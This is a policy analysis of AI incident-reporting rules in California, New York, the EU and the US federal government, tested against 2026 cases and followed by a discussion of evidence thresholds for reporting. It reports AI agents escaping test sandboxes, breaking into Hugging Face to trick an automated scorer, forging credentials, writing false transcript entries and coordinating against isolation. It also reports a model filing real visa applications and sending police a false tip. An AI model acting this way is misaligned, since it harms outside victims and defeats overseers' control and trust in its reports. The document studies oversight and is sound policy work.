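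If a model gave a user working instructions for a dangerous attack and the user turned out to be a novelist, the company would have to report the near miss, because its safeguards failed and only the user's harmless purpose prevented harm. The company would not have to report it if a filter had blocked the instructions. European aviation analysts likewise rate an event as more serious if only luck prevented a crash.

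Companies could send incomplete first reports, as long as they included what they knew, and would have to add to them as they learned more. The penalty could reach $2 million a day. The bill would also restrict the use of reports against the companies that send them.

No company would have a duty immediately, because the secretary would first have 180 days to decide which models and developers the law covers. The secretary would use capability thresholds or other criteria instead of a fixed amount of computing. Those criteria should stay useful longer than a threshold of 10^26 operations, but an official would have to judge which capabilities are dangerous before receiving any reports.

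### Where the bills stand

Neither proposal is law. In September 2026, the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte said the bill could be combined with the other parts of a larger AI package in time for a floor vote in December. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports Obernolte's effort, said that same month that he hadn't seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor. The AI Incident Reporting Act had not reached it either, and was referred to committee, according to Moran's text. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, although members can reintroduce them.

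Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have one reporting deadline instead of several. California's law already allows a less drastic approach, in which the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the designated rule also meets California's reporting duty, but if it breaks that rule, it also breaks the state law.

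### The White House demand

On 9 October 2026 the Trump administration announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The announcement, first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had set up five days earlier. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI.) Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications through a public form during testing.

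The task force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement did not specify how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

The demand therefore probably does not create a legal duty comparable to the laws above. A federal agency generally needs authority from Congress to fine a company for failing to report. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 17 October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said it was considering mandatory reporting requirements, which suggests that he regarded the matter as unfinished. The task force's recommendations are due 120 days after its creation, about 1 February 2027. Companies may well comply in the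 meantime, since few would want to be caught hiding an incident from the White House.

The administration's earlier agreement with the industry doesn't fill the gap. On 29 September the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The findings go to the company's board, and the accord adds no regulatory requirements. At a later meeting with administration officials, the signatories agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for the board committees' first compliance review by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists these and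 other milestones, but no deadline for reporting incidents to the government.

### A definition that doesn't mention deception

A week after the White House demand, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. They were the National Security Agency (NSA); NIST, which sets technical standards; and CISA, which handles cybersecurity for civilian government. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law-firm analysis in National Law Review, sets out the agencies' two main definitions.

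An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, both originate with the AI.

This definition avoids several difficulties with "deception". The developer with the log can check whether anyone told the model to switch the log off and whether doing so broke a control. The developer must still decide whether the action was "significant", but doesn't have to work out what the model intended or how likely a catastrophe has become.

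"Uninstructed" also excludes some dangerous events. If an agent obeys a command that a hacker hid in a web page, the agencies regard the action as instructed, because an adversary directed it. That makes sense if the aim is to learn when models depart from their instructions on their own, but a reporting law that borrowed the definition would need another category for hijacked agents.

Under the practices, companies should first make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, even if no system was compromised. Companies should also keep the model weights, logs and records of blocked actions that investigators would need. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted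 reasonably, so they could gain some legal force through contracts and lawsuits.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Reportable event | Harm needed? | Evidence standard | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | None given, runs from "discovering" | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
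| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Mostly, on California's model | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Yes, or a serious security breach | Suspected cause, with reasonable likelihood | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Article 55 applies since August 2025; the code is voluntary |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Yes | Reasonable likelihood of a causal link | 2, 10 or 15 days | Original start date 2 August 2026 |
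| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incident | No for weights, loss of control and deception | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | House bill |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Listed behaviour, capabilities, thefts and near misses | No | Knows or reasonably believes | 7 days, sooner for imminent harm | House bill |
| White House demand | Security incidents involving AI models | Apparently not | None reported | None reported | Announced October 2026, no stated penalty |
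| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near misses | No | None reported | None reported | Voluntary |

Suppose that in February 2027 an agent working inside a company copies its own weights to a rented server, and engineers delete the copy an hour later. Nobody is hurt. California's rule on weights wouldn't apply, and the company would have to report only if the agent had also deceived it in a way that met all five conditions. A signatory of the European code would probably have five days to report. The FRONTIER Act would give the company 72 hours, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would give it seven days. Under the federal practices, the event is a control incident, which the company may choose to share with the government.

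## Would these rules have captured the incidents and discoveries of 2026?

These rules mostly would not have captured them. In the second half of 2026, AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into another company, filed visa applications with the US government, and found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Authorities learned what the models had done largely because the companies told them. EU law may have required a report of the break-in, though lawyers disagree. No AI law in force clearly required a report of the visa applications or the cryptographic weaknesses.

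### What OpenAI knew before it disclosed the breach

The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, the company had switched off some of the safeguards that customers get. It ran the models in sandboxes without internet access, but they got out. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test.

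Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on 16 July. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, but could say only that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, not whose agent it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

A fuller account followed on 26 August in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Together they show that people at the company had seen parts of the problem almost two months before the disclosure.

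| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | Whom OpenAI told |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | No outside notice mentioned |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test whose agents were using an internal software server as a message board and a route into the network | No outside notice mentioned |
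| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of that server | The maker of the server software, on 6 July, about the flaw they had used |
| 19 July | A new alert showed suspicious activity | No outside notice mentioned |
| 20 July | The activity was probably connected with the Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's own models had carried out the attack | The public |

On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the 5 July discovery, OpenAI took the server offline and blocked the known routes, then restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later. The company says the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although the June responders had identified one. It accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster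 response.

### What the investigations found

OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research prototype that it never intended to release. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

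OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

In July, OpenAI said the models attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they got by cheating. A report filed within 15 days of 20 July would probably have given the wrong motive, which matters for a law whose criteria include whether the model was deceptive.

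The outside investigation reveals little about what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI limited the scope to the agents' behaviour, excluding its safeguards and its internal investigation, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's report notes otherwise. The evidence for the first four rows of the table therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, and a regulator would have wanted to check it.

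### Did the agents deceive OpenAI in the sense of California's law?

Nobody was injured, so only the deception category in California's SB 53 could apply. Arnold and Llerena reviewed that category in July and thought some of its conditions were arguably met, but doubted that all were. The August findings strengthen parts of the case that it applies.

The first condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques. In July, nobody had published evidence that the agents hid what they were doing, so one could argue that they had simply tried everything that might solve the task. METR then found that they had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, which is hard to describe as anything but a deceptive technique. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such false entries, although all of these were small in scale.

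It is less clear that the agents used deception against their developer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of the same work, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool a marking program. OpenAI could argue that this isn't the same as deceiving the company, and a prosecutor could reply that the program belonged to the company and that the company's staff read the same transcripts.

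The deception must also have served to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents did get past OpenAI's controls, but mostly by exploiting software flaws, and the false transcripts were an attempt to get a pass mark. The best evidence for this condition may be from 26 June, when agents used a forged credential to make themselves administrators of the internal server. That act alone could satisfy the first three conditions if tricking a computer counts as deceiving the company that runs it.

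Arnold and Llerena think the exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI. The company designed its test to bring out hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment, and apparently never considered an attack on a real business.

The remaining requirement, which they consider the hardest to satisfy, is that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack did limited financial damage, far less than the disasters the law is meant to address. Better hacking skills raise the possible harm, but so do most improvements in AI. A lawyer could argue the other side by quoting OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot" and said it showed that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. But this is evidence that the risk exists, and the law also requires a material increase.

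California decided that the hack did not have to be reported. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence about the false transcripts. His conclusion still seems defensible because of the last condition, but it means a company can lose control of its agents for days while they attack another business and not have to report it to the state. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the hack. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, says his earlier, broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack.

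Arnold and Llerena read the definitions in New York and Illinois as identical to California's, so the same doubts would arise there.

Hugging Face, the victim, had clearer reporting duties than the company whose agents attacked it. Under UK and EU data-protection law, as Mondaq explains, a victim's duty to report a breach of personal data is the same whether a person or an AI agent caused it.

### Did OpenAI have to tell the European Union?

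OpenAI told the European Commission about the incident before it told the public, according to officials quoted in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). It is disputed whether OpenAI was required to report it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

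The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An attack on dozens of another company's servers appears to qualify. If the five days ran from 20 July, the report would have been due on 25 July.

The main argument against a duty to report is that the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the act's scope. If they are right, whether the attack was reportable could depend on which model did the damage. The attack involved both the unreleased prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but Greenblatt's figures suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The same attack by the prototype alone might not have been reportable, even though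 it would have harmed Hugging Face just as much.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which it has had the power to enforce since 2 August.

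The legal definition of a serious incident is open to interpretation, as one of OpenAI's reports shows. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's took over a little-used German wiki for software developers. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the legal definition, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and property damage was slight. The Commission hasn't said when it received the report or which article the report came under.

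The second event was a security incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code. OpenAI filed no formal report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv, the act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. So OpenAI reported one event that may have fallen below the threshold but didn't formally report another, and outsiders can't tell whether it applied a consistent test.

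One reason to report a doubtful case is that reporting carries little legal risk. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which the Commission confirmed when it published its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The alert of 27 June is different because it came before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hennis points out that the code mentions near misses only as something companies must consider in their own risk assessments. OpenAI might have had to reconsider its safety framework after the alert without having to tell the AI Office why.

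### Could a stricter rule have brought an earlier report?

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, on the same day as a separate bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). The Act would probably have covered the attack as a "loss of control", since that category does not require an injury.

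The AI Incident Reporting Act would have covered it more clearly, because the agents bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access. OpenAI might have claimed the bill's exception for evaluations, arguing that its commercial safeguards would have caught the behaviour. But the exception applies only if the behaviour came solely from a test designed to elicit it, and agents had started using message boards in May, during ordinary training.

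Whether a report would have been due before the attack depends largely on which date counts as the date of awareness. If the reporting period had started with the alert of 27 June, a report would have been due on 30 June under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit and on 4 July under the other bill's seven-day limit. Both dates are at least a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under California's 15-day limit, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If the period had started on 20 July, every report would have arrived after the damage.

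OpenAI could reasonably have argued for the later date. The on-call staff in June knew what the agents were doing but didn't consider it serious enough to stop the test. The FRONTIER Act leaves open whose knowledge counts, so the company could claim that it learned of the loss of control only when its leaders did.

An early report might also have changed nothing, because the recipient would have had to see more significance in it than OpenAI's responders did and then act within about 10 days.

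### Anthropic's 20 visa applications

The next case involved far less damage. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026 (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

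Anthropic told the government itself, and the episode became public in early October, more than four months after the first applications. Anthropic presumably hadn't noticed those applications in May, or it would have fixed the practice form before the model did the same thing in August.

A second episode from the same disclosure suggests when Anthropic found out about the visa applications. In July, one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained that it had taken about two months to detect and report. Anthropic disclosed the tip and the visa applications together, so it probably found both in the same review of what its models had done during tests.

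If so, Anthropic was quick by the standards of most reporting laws. It told the government within a few weeks of finding the applications, and perhaps within 15 days. But a time limit that runs from discovery gives a company no reason to discover anything sooner. The consumer-product rules impute knowledge to companies, but none of the AI laws or bills does. Hugging Face could see that somebody was attacking it, but a consular official who receives an incomplete visa application can't tell that an AI model sent it.

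Even if Anthropic had noticed in May, it would probably have had no legal duty to report. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic, so the event fits none of California's categories. It also seems well below the EU's threshold for a serious incident. The FRONTIER Act would apply only if a model that uses the wrong website counts as out of control. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers attempts to gain unauthorised access, but the model submitted a public form, which anyone may do.

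The federal practices of October 2026 fit much better. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a "control incident", because the operator told the model to stay in a practice environment and it crossed into a real one. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. Anthropic could still dispute whether 20 forms that nobody processed were "significant".

This minor event also led the White House to demand disclosure. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

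### A discovery with no incident

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The government probably knew by 2 December, when the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer standards. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had learned of the discovery from the US government and confirmed that it was new and valid.

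The companies reported that their models could do something with serious consequences, not that any theft, escape or injury had occurred. In this report's terms that is a pure discovery, and the incident laws don't cover it. None of California's four categories includes a capability, and on Arnold and Llerena's reading, the New York and Illinois laws don't cover one either. The reporting duty in Article 55 of the EU's act applies only to serious incidents. A signatory of the European code would have to describe such a capability in its safety report, but only when it put the model on the market. The federal practices don't apply either, because finding a weakness during a test doesn't breach any control.

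California's other duty, the recurring report on internal use that the law firm O'Melveny describes, comes closer to covering the finding. A company could mention the finding there, if only briefly, but might reasonably leave it out. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and it fits less well when a model finds the weakness and a person exploits it.

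Who receives the report matters more in this case than in the other two. A state emergency office can do little about a flaw in encryption that the whole internet uses, while the National Security Agency can warn the people who run sensitive networks. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' internal-use assessments, so even a detailed summary might never have reached anyone who could act on it.

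Of the two House bills, only the AI Incident Reporting Act would directly require a report from the developer. Its list includes capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks. The evidence standard would be easy to meet, because other mathematicians can check whether an attack works. Any dispute would be about consequences, since a company could argue that a weakness nobody can exploit yet doesn't "materially" help an attacker. That seems a weak defence, because the bill requires only that the capability *could* help, and the finding was serious enough for both companies to take to the government.

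The FRONTIER Act might lead to a report indirectly, if an outside verifier heard about the discovery and decided that it invalidated the last assessment of the company.

### The three cases against the rules

The grid treats each rule as if it had applied when the events happened. "Disputed" means lawyers or officials have disagreed in public or found the law arguable, and "unclear" means the rule's wording could support either answer.

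| Rule | Hugging Face attack | Visa applications | Cryptography discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, incident report | Disputed: state officials say no, Arnold and Llerena call it unclear | No | No |
| California, summary of internal risk | Possibly, in brief | Unlikely | Possibly, in brief |
| New York and Illinois | Disputed, for the same reasons as in California | No | No |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | Disputed: Bastians and Herbosch say yes, other lawyers point to the research exemption | Probably not | No |
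| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control | Unclear | Not from the developer, possibly from a verifier |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| White House demand | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Yes | Probably | No |

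## How much evidence should trigger a report?

If missing a danger would do far more harm than sending a needless report, a law should require reports on fairly weak evidence, even though most will be false alarms. This holds under a wide range of assumptions about AI tests. The case is weaker if a report itself does serious damage, for example by halting a product's release, or if the recipient gets more reports than it can read.

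### Five standards, from weakest to strongest

The weakest standard is any indication at all. In 2005 a London judge told a jury that "any inkling or fleeting thought" that money might be criminal was enough to count as suspicion. The Court of Appeal, in *R v Da Silva*, upheld the conviction but said those words could mislead. It said that to suspect something, a person must think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true, and that a vague feeling of unease isn't enough. Some reporting rules come close to the weakest standard. According to JD Supra, the US Defense Department's rule covers cyber incidents that "may have" occurred.

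Reasonable suspicion also requires facts that someone else could check. In *George v Rockett* (1990), a dispute over a search warrant, the High Court of Australia held that "reasonable grounds" means facts that would make a reasonable person suspect the same thing. The suspicion can still fall well short of proof.

Reasonable belief needs facts that point more clearly to the conclusion. The High Court described belief as an inclination to accept a proposition rather than reject it, and said that its grounds may leave something to "surmise or conjecture". Those grounds don't have to prove that the proposition is more likely true than false. New York's AI law kept the reasonable belief standard in its final text, quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

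CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has proposed the same standard for power companies, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. It accepts that companies may need some preliminary analysis to form a reasonable belief, but expects this to take hours rather than days, according to Data Protection Report. AI developers might need longer, because repeating a test and reading the transcripts can take weeks.

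"More likely than not" means a probability above 50% and is the usual standard of proof in civil lawsuits. "Confirmed" means there is almost no doubt, as with a positive laboratory test for Ebola.

The developer whose model switched off a log in four of 800 runs would need roughly this under each standard:

| Standard | What the developer needs before it must report |
|---|---|
| Any indication | One transcript in which the model seems to have switched off the log |
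| Reasonable suspicion | Records showing that the model gave the command and then told its operators that the log was running |
| Reasonable belief | The same records, and enough checking to make innocent explanations, such as a software crash, look doubtful |
| More likely than not | Evidence that deception is more probable than all the innocent explanations put together |
| Confirmed | A positive result on an accepted test for deception, which doesn't exist |

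A law can also set different standards for different facts, such as requiring more certainty that an event happened than that it is dangerous. Under the EU's data-protection law, the time limit for reporting starts when an organisation has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data, according to the EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Data Breach Notification Examples* explains that the organisation must then tell the regulator unless the breach is "unlikely" to put anyone at risk. This approach would suit the developer with the log, who can be almost certain what the model did while only suspecting that the model is deceptive.

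### How doctors and bankers read the words

People who have to apply these standards often read them differently from the courts. In *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022) compared German doctors with 1,249 Pennsylvania paediatricians surveyed in 2005. Researchers had asked the Pennsylvania doctors how probable child abuse must be to count as "reasonable suspicion", the standard at which they must report it. Of these doctors, 68.5% said 50% or more, which is much stricter than anything in *George v Rockett*.

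Many of the doctors also contradicted themselves. On a separate question, most accepted that abuse could be as low as the second to fifth most likely explanation for a child's injuries, but an explanation with a probability above 50% must be the most likely one.

British banks, by contrast, tend to report on too little evidence. Their staff can face prosecution if they suspect money laundering and don't report it. The Law Commission (2019), which reviews the law of England and Wales, read 563 reports in which businesses, mostly banks, had asked the authorities for consent to a transaction. Only 85.6% met the *Da Silva* test of suspicion, and only 52.4% gave any objective grounds. One bank reported a payment of under £100 to an ordinary shop in Amsterdam because the customer could, in theory, have been buying something that a drug user might use.

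The Law Commission decided against defining suspicion in the statute and instead recommended official guidance on how to apply the term. An AI law would probably need guidance too. Engineers who read "reasonable suspicion" as the Pennsylvania doctors did would not report many of the test results that the law was intended to cover.

### Comparing the costs of two mistakes

One way to choose a standard is to compare the harm from a needless report, F, with the harm from missing a real danger, M. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous trait.

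- If the developer reports, it makes a mistake only when the trait is absent, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
- If the developer stays silent, it makes a mistake only when the trait is present, so the expected cost is p × M.

Reporting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as a needless report, then F = 1 and M = 50, and the developer should report once the probability of danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

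Doctors have used this reasoning since 1975 to decide when to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. The formula for reporting is the same, with M in place of B and F in place of H. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea to other decisions, including whether to refer a patient to a higher level of care. Reporting a test result is similar to referring a patient, because it passes the problem to someone who may know more.

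Under the formula, the stricter standard of "more likely than not" minimises total harm only if F equals M, meaning that missing a dangerous model is no worse than filling in a form for a safe one.

M should include only harm that a report could prevent. If the authority could prevent the harm one time in ten, M would fall from 50 to 5 and the threshold would rise to about 17%.

### What one positive test shows

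Suppose that 2% of models have a dangerous trait. A test detects 80% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If developers tested 10,000 models and repeated the test on every model it flagged, they would get these results:

| | Models with the trait | Models without it | Chance that a model in this row has the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
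| Flagged once | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Flagged twice | 128 | about 25 | 84% |

After one positive result, the probability is 160 out of 650, or about 25%. That is far above the 2% threshold but well below "more likely than not". If developers reported every first positive, about three in four reports would be false alarms.

A single positive result should trigger a report if, as assumed here, missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as filing a needless report. Waiting for a second positive would avoid about 465 needless reports, but the second test would miss 32 of the dangerous models that the first one caught. Those misses would be as bad as 1,600 needless reports. A model with one positive and one negative result still has about a 6% chance of having the trait.

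In this example, the formula alone would also require developers to report every model they build before testing it, because an untested model has a 2% chance of having the trait, slightly above the threshold of 1/51. The legal idea of reasonable suspicion avoids this problem because it requires some factual basis for suspecting a particular model. A positive test provides that basis, but the 2% chance does not, because it applies equally to every untested model.

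### What 100 clean runs show

The second team in the log example ran 100 tests and found nothing. If the model misbehaves at a rate r and the runs are independent, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − r)^100, which falls to 5% when r is about 3%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3%.

The first team's rate of 0.5% is well within that bound. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so the second team would need about 600 clean runs to lower it to 0.5% and about 30,000 to lower it to one in 10,000. Even a rate that low could matter for a model that people use millions of times a day.

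A small search that finds no evidence of harm proves little. In February 2022, hackers attacked computers belonging to Australian Clinical Labs, a medical testing company, and demanded a ransom. The company's contractor monitored three of at least 127 affected computers and saw no sign that data had left, so the company decided it had nothing to report. In June, data stolen from its systems appeared on the dark web. The hackers had taken personal information about more than 223,000 people.

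The Federal Court of Australia, in *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* (2025), held that the company had reasonable grounds for suspicion by 2 March 2022, regardless of what its contractor said, and that it was unreasonable to rely on an assessment of only three of the 127 computers. If 13 of the 127 had shown signs of theft, a random sample of three would have missed all of them about 72% of the time. The court ordered the company to pay A$5.8 million, including A$800,000 each for the poor assessment and for reporting late.

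### When the tests share a flaw

All these calculations assume that the test results are independent, but results from AI tests often aren't. Suppose the second team's 100 runs were ten scenarios with ten slightly different wordings each, and the model behaved the same way whatever the wording. The team would have only ten independent results, and the upper bound would rise from 3% to 26%. Anthropic's sandbox test, which reused 26 sandboxes, had a similar structure.

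Evaluation awareness is a worse problem, because more runs don't help if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of episodes. If a tester had 100 clean runs and could trust only the four in which the model didn't consider this possibility, the upper bound would be 53%. That is probably too pessimistic, but nobody knows how many of the other 96 runs to count.

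Flaws shared by both tests can also make a second positive result look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose an oddly worded instruction causes many of the first test's false alarms and the second test repeats it, so that half of the safe models flagged once are flagged again. The probability that a model flagged twice is dangerous would then be about 34% instead of 84%. A second test provides much stronger evidence if a different team designs it from scratch.

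### Changing the assumptions

The 2% base rate is invented, and nobody has a real figure to replace it. Researchers disagree about how common deceptive models are, partly because they disagree about what counts as deception. The error rates are just as uncertain for traits with no settled test. This table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column gives the lowest ratio of M to F at which a developer should report a single positive result.

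| Assumption | After one positive | After two independent positives | M must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25% | 84% | 3 × F |
| Only 0.1% of models have the trait | 1.6% | 20% | 62 × F |
| 10% of models have the trait | 64% | 97% | 0.6 × F |
| The test wrongly flags 20% of safe models | 7.5% | 25% | 12 × F |
| The test detects only 40% of dangerous models | 14% | 57% | 6 × F |

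If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a needless report, a single positive result justifies a report in every row except the one where the trait is very rare. The exact ratio usually matters little. A ratio of 15 would lead to the same decisions in all five rows.

Two experts who put the base rate of danger at 0.1% and 10% would conclude from the same positive test result that the chance of danger was 1.6% and 64%, respectively, and current tests couldn't show which of them was right. A standard of "more likely than not" would therefore make the duty to report depend on the base rate they disagree about. Under a 2% threshold, they would still disagree about whether to report, but the lower estimate would fall just short.

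### When cheap reports use up the reader's time

The formula treats each report separately, but investigating one report leaves less time for others. Suppose the authority can investigate only 100 of the 650 models flagged once in the original example, and picks them at random. It would find about 25 dangerous ones. If developers reported only models flagged twice, the authority would receive about 153 reports and find about 84 dangerous models by investigating 100 of them. It would find more than three times as many dangerous models under the stricter standard, even though developers would report fewer of them.

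The FDA's cancer office found that this can happen with drug reports. Britain's financial intelligence unit was receiving about 2,000 reports per working day when the Law Commission studied it. An expert group quoted by CIPL, a privacy think tank, found that organisations tend to report data breaches that are probably below the legal threshold because they fear a fine for misjudging. CISA estimates that its proposed rule could produce at least 210,000 reports by 2033, and Morrison Foerster expects far more in *CISA’s Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities*. CISA had still not published the final rule in September 2026, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026).

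Authorities can prioritize reports, though, rather than pick them at random. If each report states whether a second test was positive, the authority can start with the models for which it was and use any remaining time on the others. A low standard then adds little work beyond sorting the reports. Few companies build the most capable models, so an AI authority should also receive far fewer reports than a financial one, unless the law covers every minor case of an agent bypassing a safeguard.

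### Should the standard depend on what happens next?

The strongest reason to link the standard to a report's consequences is that those consequences change F, the harm from a needless report. If a report automatically stopped a model's release, F might be 20 instead of 1. With M still at 50, the threshold would rise from 2% to 29%, and a single positive in the original example would no longer be enough. Doctors adjust their thresholds in the same way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

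British money-laundering law sets the same threshold, suspicion, for two kinds of report. Some reports go into a database for investigators to search. Others ask for consent to a transaction, which the bank must then hold while officials decide, and these can do much more harm to an innocent customer. One barrister told the Law Commission that his bank had frozen his personal and business accounts at Christmas, leaving him with £20 in cash.

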